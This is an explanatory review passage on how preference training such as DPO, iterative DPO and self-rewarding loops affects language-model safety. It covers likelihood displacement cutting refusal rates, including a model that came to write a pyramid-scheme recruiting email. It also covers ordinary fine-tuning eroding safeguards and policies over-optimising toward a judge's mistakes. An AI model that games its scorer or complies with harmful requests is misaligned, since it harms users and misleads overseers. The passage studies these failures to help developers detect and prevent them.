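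Adjusting β, the strength of the KL penalty, couldn't solve the problem. A small β gave the best results with a reliable judge, but with the unreliable judge it let the policy learn the judge's mistakes. A large β prevented this but also kept the policy close to an SFT model that had learned from faulty demonstrations, so it couldn't correct much. DPO with an explicit preference model had earlier withstood random errors in 30 per cent of the labels, but a small model's errors are systematic, which makes them easier for a policy to learn.

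Ye and colleagues propose using the same comparisons to repair the demonstrations instead. Their method, iterative label refinement, works like this:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Let each model write new responses for the half it hasn't seen.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new response with the existing demonstration, and replace the demonstration if the new one wins. At most 15 per cent of the data changes per round.
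4. Train a new model from scratch on the updated demonstrations, and repeat.

The judge's mistakes still get into the data, but they don't build up in the weights of one continually trained model. Label refinement beat DPO in all four settings with simulated supervisors, including the safety task.

This is evidence about the two-stage recipe as much as about DPO, since preferences did help when they were used to improve the data for imitation. It is limited evidence about safety. The score on the safety task was how often GPT-4o judged a model's response better than a reference answer, on a mixture of ordinary and unsafe instructions. That score can fall because a model has become less useful, even if it complies with harmful requests just as often. Label refinement again did better in a study Ye and colleagues ran with people who had to write and compare answers quickly, but that study included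 no unsafe instructions.

### Does the added safety last?

Companies often fine-tune a finished model for their own purposes, which can weaken its safeguards even if the new data are harmless. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, tested whether training a model on preference pairs drawn from its own responses makes its safeguards last longer.

The study that introduced NEST used 10,000 prompts and three models that could follow instructions but had little or no safety training. It trained one copy of each model with DPO on pairs from an existing safety dataset, and another on pairs produced by NEST, which samples 50 candidate responses per prompt from the model itself. One network scores each candidate's helpfulness, r, and another scores its harm, c, which is negative for safe responses. The preferred response is the safe candidate with the lowest product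 r × c. A helpful and clearly safe response with r = 2 and c = −3 scores −6, so it is preferred to a curt refusal with r = −1 and c = −5, which scores 5. The rejected response is normally the most harmful candidate, and a prompt with no safe candidate yields no pair.

After DPO, all the models had further SFT on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that got a response rated at least 3 out of 5 for harmfulness.

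| Model | Pairs | Harmful after DPO (%) | Harmful after further SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Dataset | 0.1 | 75.4 |
| Mistral | Own responses (NEST) | 0.2 | 71.3 |
| Alpaca | Dataset | 66.3 | 86.8 |
| Alpaca | Own responses (NEST) | 58.1 | 84.4 |
| Vicuna | Dataset | 7.6 | 48.5 |
| Vicuna | Own responses (NEST) | 3.5 | 45.8 |

The models trained on their own responses were 2 to 4 points safer in all three cases, but ordinary fine-tuning reduced safety by far more than that. Mistral's share of harmful answers rose from almost zero to more than 70 per cent with either kind of preference pair.

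Zhang and colleagues conclude that NEST improves retention. However, the harmful share rose slightly more after NEST than after training on the dataset for both Alpaca (26 points against 20) and Vicuna (42 against 41). The NEST versions of these two models were safer at the end because they had been safer at the start. Mistral was the only model whose harmful share rose less after NEST.

The Alpaca results are also a reason to doubt that the source of the responses explains the difference. An Alpaca model wrote the responses in the existing dataset, so both sets of pairs used to train Alpaca came from Alpaca itself or a closely related model. NEST still did 8 points better after DPO, perhaps because it selected from 50 candidates and favoured safe responses that were also helpful. NEST's models scored slightly lower after DPO on word overlap with reference answers, a rough measure of usefulness,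 but this difference almost disappeared after the further training.

The wording of refusals may matter more for how long safety lasts. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with the same few words. Zhang and colleagues found that a model learns a fixed refusal much as it learns any unrelated fixed sentence. The refusal was improbable under the original model, and its gradient at the output layer was about eight times as large as that of a natural response written for the request. They suggest that such a habit is quick to learn and easy to overwrite because it has little connection to the rest of what the model has learned.

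One experiment used SFT alone, first on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests and then on 10,000 more harmless ones. When the training responses to harmful requests were fixed refusals, Llama-3-8B's share of harmful answers was 41.9 per cent after the first stage and 79.8 per cent after the second. When the responses explained why the particular request was harmful, the shares were 35.1 and 60.6 per cent. Two other models showed the same pattern. The benefit of DPO over SFT therefore depends partly on the quality of the SFT demonstrations, and comparing DPO with SFT on fixed refusals puts SFT at a disadvantage.

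Zhang and colleagues also state that DPO made models safer than SFT did. But they used different models and training data for the two methods, and they report no results for the DPO models before DPO. The low rates of harmful answers from Mistral and Vicuna may be due in large part to the instruction training those models already had. Alpaca still gave 58 per cent harmful answers after the better version of DPO, which made it less safe than every model trained by SFT on the explanatory responses.

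## When does training on its own samples make a policy less safe?

Preference training can make a policy less safe even when the developer's only aim is safety. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train two language models solely to refuse harmful requests, using pairs of each model's own responses. Gemma-2B-IT refused 80.5 per cent of the training requests before DPO and 54.8 per cent afterwards. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and both models showed similar drops on new requests. The training didn't encourage helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result.

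### Both probabilities can fall

The DPO loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected outputs, so both can become less probable while the loss decreases. Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for such a fall in the chosen outputs' average log-probability. The loss does not control which other outputs become more probable. Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to equally good outputs, such as the same refusal in other words, but Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse ones.

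*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the logarithms in the loss make it easier to reduce the loss by lowering the rejected output's probability than by raising the chosen output's. Cutting the rejected output's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces the loss as much as doubling the chosen output's from 0.3 to 0.6. If the rejected output's probability falls to zero, the loss reaches its minimum whatever the chosen output's probability.

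Razin and colleagues produced the effect with one-word answers to a single prompt, which asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell at one stage from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

In that case the reversal was brief. After 5 of the 100 training steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average, but by step 25 variants of "no" with a leading space had gained the most. A developer who stopped training during the reversal would still have had a model that tended to give the opposite answer.

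To see how this can happen, we need to know how a language model picks a token. It represents the text so far as a vector, its internal state, and has another vector for each token. A token's score is the inner product of the two vectors, and the scores determine the probabilities. Suppose, in an invented example with two dimensions, that the token vectors are

- "No" = (−2, 0)
- "Never" = (−3, 1)
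- "Yes" = (2, 0).

Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (1, −1). A move of (0.5, −0.5) changes the score of "No" by −1, that of "Never" by −2 and that of "Yes" by +1. If the three words started with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, they end with 0.28, 0.03 and 0.69. "No" is now eight times as probable as "Never" instead of three times, so the loss has improved, but the most likely answer is "Yes". "Never" is the stronger negative, so moving away from it means moving towards "Yes". (Training also adjusts the token vectors themselves, which helps "No" and which the example leaves out.)

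For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S⁺ be the sum of the model's internal states as it reads through the chosen response, and S⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

CHES = S⁺·S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖²

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. To test the score, researchers ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this loss of probability.

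### Pairs of two refusals

The refusal experiment used about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose between the two.

Both models were already fairly safe, so both responses were refusals for over 70 per cent of prompts. Training lowered the probability of the dispreferred refusal, and the probability of the preferred one fell too. For example, both of Llama's initial responses refused to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after DPO it wrote the email. Refusal rates also dropped when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, and when they trained only on pairs of two non-refusals.

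They tested three remedies. The first adds an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the chosen response. The second replaces the model's own responses with a refusal and a non-refusal from other models, both labelled by people. The third keeps only the 5 per cent of the original pairs with the lowest CHES scores, with the scores adjusted for length because long rejected responses tend to score high. The table gives the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability.

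| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the least similar 5 per cent | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

The last row shows that displacement is harder to detect than its definition suggests. After filtering, the chosen responses still became much less probable. For a response of 100 tokens, a change of −45.7 makes the average token 37 per cent less probable. Yet the models refused more often, so most of the lost probability must have gone to other refusals. A falling chosen probability is therefore a reason to check the policy, but it doesn't prove harm. The loss and ranking accuracy are no better at detecting harm, since Menezes and colleagues' model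 ranked its training pairs almost perfectly and refused none of 16 new requests. The reliable check is to have the policy generate its own answers to new harmful requests after each round and count the refusals.

The evidence for these remedies has weaknesses. Keeping five per cent of the pairs left only about 18, and refusals fell again when Razin and colleagues kept more than 15 per cent. They also chose the highest learning rate at which the loss still fell, which was five times higher for the models' own pairs than for the human-labelled ones. Part of the benefit of the human-labelled pairs may therefore come from the lower learning rate, and training on the models' own pairs at a lower rate might have reduced refusals less.

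The experiment ran for one round, but later rounds of iterative DPO could make the problem worse, because as the policy becomes safer, more of its pairs contain no difference in safety. If a policy refuses 80 per cent of harmful requests, two random responses are both refusals 64 per cent of the time. If it refuses 95 per cent, both are refusals 90 per cent of the time. In *More is Less*, by contrast, training on a model's own responses gave the lowest attack success rates, but each pair consisted of the best and worst responses according to a reward model, which probably differed more in safety than random pairs do.

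### Later explanations

Later papers accept that displacement happens but attribute it to different causes. In one experiment from *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single training step on a preference pair also raised the probability of a response similar in meaning to the chosen one, but barely changed the probability of an unrelated response. If lowering the probability of a rejected response affects similar responses in the same way, it will also lower the probability of a chosen response that resembles the rejected one.

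*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives that a training step raises the chosen response's probability when that response's gradient is larger than the rejected one's. If the chosen response loses probability, the rejected one loses more, so the gap between them still widens.

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) identifies two problems specific to safety training. DPO's updates shrink once the gap between the safe and unsafe responses is wide, even if the policy still rarely produces the safe one. DPO also has no penalty for responses outside the training data, so their scores can rise unnoticed. This matters because users can phrase a harmful request in almost unlimited ways.

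The proposed remedies differ accordingly. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses a separate method for pairs with a small margin. It also notes that researchers who blame similar pairs have measured similarity in different ways. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the loss by replacing the KL divergence.

Even if similar pairs cause displacement, DriveDPO may not be prone to it. DriveDPO rejects trajectories that lie close to the human path, but Razin and colleagues' theory concerns how similar the two outputs are inside the network, which a distance in metres doesn't measure. Its pairs also always differ in simulated safety, unlike two refusals, and its auxiliary loss directly supports safe trajectories. Recording the probability of the chosen trajectories, and of unsafe ones outside the pairs, would show whether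 driving policies have the same problem.

### An unstable robot policy

In *PrefPI*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran into a related failure when they used iterative DPO as a baseline for their own method of steering robot arms. Their policies generate movements by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The probability of a finished movement is hard to calculate, so a variant called Diffusion-DPO instead uses the policy's error in removing noise, which is lower when the movement fits the policy better.

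Let A be the fall in this error on preferred movements, and B the rise in the error on rejected ones, both compared with the reference policy. The loss is

L = −log σ(β(A + B))

When Rho and colleagues applied this loss repeatedly, training was unstable, because the policy could reduce the loss by getting worse at rejected movements without getting better at preferred ones. For example, if A = −0.01 and B = 0.10, the policy has become slightly worse at the preferred movements, but the loss has still fallen because the policy has become worse at the rejected ones by a larger amount, making the sum 0.09.

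They made several changes to stabilise it:

- They capped B at 0.02 in the loss and added a penalty for any rise beyond the cap. In the example, the sum falls from 0.09 to 0.01, so there is little to gain from damaging the rejected movements.
- They kept a store of 40 preferred and 50 rejected attempts, replacing the oldest as new ones came in, so that training did not depend on a single batch.
- They limited the size of each gradient and used a running average of the policy's parameters.

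Rho and colleagues report that these changes made training substantially more stable, but don't separate their effects. The stabilised baseline changed the robot's behaviour, though consistently less than PrefPI did. The preferences concerned speed, distance and success, so the experiment is evidence about stability rather than safety. Plotting A and B separately would reveal this failure early, while their sum hides it.

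### No safe output to choose

Even a stable loss and a perfect scorer can't help if the policy never samples a safe output. If a safe output has a probability of 0.01, eight samples contain none 92 per cent of the time (0.99⁸ = 0.92). With 1,024 samples, the number DriveDPO uses, the chance of finding none falls to about 0.003 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of finding at least one requires about 300 samples, which take little compute for a policy that chooses among fixed trajectories but a lot for one that writes long answers.

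Models that have already had preference training may produce little variety, however many samples are drawn. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct to each of 50 questions and grouped them by meaning. All ten answers fell into one group for 78 or 92 per cent of the questions, depending on the software used to measure similarity. A stricter similarity threshold reduced these figures to 14 and 52 per cent, so the exact extent of the repetition is uncertain.

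Razin and colleagues' result for pairs of non-refusals suggests that training on pairs in which both answers are harmful can reduce refusals further. NEST avoids this by discarding prompts that produce such pairs.

But discarding also removes the prompts on which the policy most needs to improve. Suppose a developer has 1,000 easier prompts, on which half of the policy's answers are safe, and 1,000 harder ones, on which 1 per cent are. With eight samples per prompt, about 992 of the easier prompts will have both a safe and an unsafe candidate, but only about 77 of the harder ones will. Average safety on the training pairs could look good while the policy learned almost nothing about the harder prompts.

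Adding demonstrations addresses the cause. If imitation raises the probability of a safe output from 0.01 to 0.30, eight samples have a 94 per cent chance of including at least one, which gives preference training a safe output to favour. Rho and colleagues had to do this on a real robot arm because the general-purpose policy they started from never completed the task. They trained it on 100 demonstrations before collecting preferences.

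Demonstrations aren't always necessary, because a policy can sometimes reach new behaviour in small steps. In another test on the arm, Rho and colleagues preferred attempts that lifted an object higher. After three rounds and 150 labelled attempts, PrefPI raised the height from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres, with no demonstrations of the higher lift. This worked because each round contained some attempts that lifted the object a little higher than the rest. A driving policy could likewise learn to keep slightly more distance each round. There may be no intermediate steps between refusing and complying.

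How much higher preference training can make a policy lift depends on how varied the demonstrations are. In simulation, Rho and colleagues trained one policy on demonstrated lifts between 12.5 and 17.5 centimetres and another on lifts between 14 and 16. After preference training, the policy trained on the wider range reached about 24 centimetres and succeeded in over 85 per cent of attempts. The other reached about 20 centimetres and succeeded about half the time.

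No experiment described here compares discarding and demonstrations on the same prompts. A developer can at least detect the problem by recording how often each type of prompt produces no safe candidates.

### Feedback from one round to the next

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse what happens over many rounds when a policy supplies its own samples and reference policy. They work mainly with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. The solution of each round is

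π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(β·q(y))

where π₀ is that round's reference policy and q(y) is the probability that people prefer y to a response drawn from the sampling distribution. Their β is an inverse temperature, so a larger value moves the policy further from the reference policy, the opposite of DPO's β.

Suppose people prefer response A to response B 70 per cent of the time. Against a sample of A, response A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.3. Against a sample of B, they score 0.7 and 0.5. The difference is 0.2 either way, so with β = 5 each round multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by e^(5 × 0.2), or about 2.72. The table shows the probability of A if both start equal.

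| Reference policy | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshed each round | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Fixed | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Thirty per cent of people prefer B throughout, but B has almost disappeared after three rounds with a refreshed reference policy.

Chen and colleagues also study mixtures. Let α be the weight of the current policy in the reference policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a fully refreshed one. Let λ be the share of samples that come from the current policy rather than a fixed source. In the example, the probability of A settles at 0.88 when α = 0.5 and at more than 0.9999 when α = 0.9.

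They prove that two kinds of failure can occur:

- **Collapse.** When the preferences form a consistent ranking that meets a further strength condition, a fully refreshed reference policy drives all the probability to the top response. With α below 1, the policy never collapses completely, but it can come as close as we like when βλ/(1 − α) is large enough.
- **Oscillation.** Preferences can also be circular, for example when people judge different pairs by different qualities. If each of three responses beats the next with probability 0.5 + a, the policy fails to settle when α² + a²β²λ²/3 is greater than 1.

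They also give a condition that guarantees convergence to a single policy from any starting point:

α + (βλ/2)·‖M‖ < 1

where M is the table of preference probabilities with 0.5 subtracted from each entry, and ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. For three circular preferences of 70 per cent, with β = 5 and all samples from the current policy, the condition requires α below 0.13. Oscillation is certain only above 0.82, so the guarantee is cautious. Lowering α, β or λ makes the process more stable.

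A policy can converge and still be unsafe. Collapse may be welcome if the response the scorer ranks highest is safe, but it is dangerous if that response is unsafe, or if the policy's samples become so alike that later pairs no longer expose its remaining faults. Developers can check for collapse by measuring the variety of samples in each round, and for oscillation by tracking the probabilities of a fixed set of responses.

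These results are mostly theoretical. Chen and colleagues tested them by applying the formula for up to 3,000 rounds, using preferences derived from HelpSteer with four responses per prompt, but they didn't train a language model. In these tests, larger values of α and βλ produced stronger oscillation or more concentrated policies. For DPO, they found the same general behaviour but could prove only weaker results, because its solution has no closed form when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

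### Training towards the scorer's mistakes

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's score rises while its real quality falls, because it has learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Drawing more candidates can make this worse. Suppose 2 per cent of a policy's answers are harmful ones that the scorer mistakenly ranks above all others. A set of eight candidates includes at least one such answer 15 per cent of the time, and a set of 64 includes one 73 per cent of the time. Drawing more samples therefore raises the chance of finding both rare safe answers and harmful answers that the scorer wrongly prefers.

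Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on helpfulness prompts for three rounds of iterative DPO with a refreshed reference policy. They swapped 10 per cent of the labels at random. The win rate peaked in the second round and fell in the third. This is consistent with mistakes building up through the reference policy, although the experiment measured helpfulness, not safety.

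The proposed remedy averages the parameters of the policies from all rounds so far, using learned weights, and takes the result as the next reference policy. It reached a win rate of 68.4 per cent against the SFT model. Without a term that keeps the weights spread out, the average relied mostly on a single policy and the win rate was 63.0 per cent, so mixing several rounds helped. A simpler option in this case would have been to test each round's policy with a separate judge and keep the policy from the second round.

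Ten per cent is a plausible amount of noise. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that a reward model scores the rejected response at least as high as the chosen one in 20 to 30 per cent of the pairs in popular preference datasets. In these cases, either the dataset or the reward model could be wrong.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence about safety. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B answer safety-related questions, judge its own answers and train on the resulting pairs for three rounds. The model's judgements initially agreed with those of GPT-5, the outside standard, in 84.8 per cent of cases, and the researchers lowered this figure by flipping correct labels. GPT-5 also rated the quality of the answers, which started at 89.9 per cent.

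| Initial agreement with GPT-5 (%) | Change in answer quality after three rounds (points) |
|---|---|
| 84.8 | +2.3 |
| 80.6 | +0.3 |
| 76.3 | −6.1 |
| 72.1 | −13.3 |
| 17.0 | −78.3 |

Self-training stopped helping at around 80 per cent agreement, even though most labels were still right. The threshold was different for a smaller model, so 80 per cent is not a general rule.

In a second test, they froze the judge after the first update while the policy continued to train. When initial agreement was 72.1 per cent, quality fell by only 0.1 points over the remaining rounds, compared with 12.8 when the model kept judging itself. Most of that decline therefore came from the judge getting worse along with the policy. Freezing the judge limited the damage much less when the labels were very poor. With initial agreement at 17.0 per cent, quality fell by about 30 points in the first update and by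 another 6.0 afterwards, despite the frozen judge.

Developers can also use Zhu and colleagues' measure as a warning sign. In each round, an outside judge labels a sample of the policy's new answers, and the developer checks how often the scorer agrees. With 400 answers and agreement near 80 per cent, the margin of error is about 4 points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 85 to 72 per cent. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies the same problem with a much larger reward model in place of human judges. Whether the outside judge is a person or a model, it must not share the scorer's systematic errors.

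### What an added imitation loss can repair

Adding an imitation (SFT) loss is the most direct remedy for displacement, but its weight needs tuning. Razin and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and chose the one that gave the most refusals, which was 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma.

Whether an imitation loss helps with the other failures depends on what it imitates. The SFT term imitates the chosen response in each pair, so if all the candidates are harmful, or the scorer ranks a harmful one highest, it trains the policy to produce a harmful response. An imitation loss on separate demonstrations avoids this weakness because it can teach a safe response that the policy never sampled and the scorer never ranked. DriveDPO's auxiliary loss comes close to this, although the simulator's scores still affect its target.

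A developer can also leave out the rejected outputs. Rho and colleagues tested a method that repeatedly imitates the policy's own preferred attempts. It slightly outperformed PrefPI on two of three simulated tasks where the starting policy succeeded about half the time, so a preference loss isn't always necessary when good attempts are common. The same method had little effect on tasks that required behaviour outside the policy's usual range.
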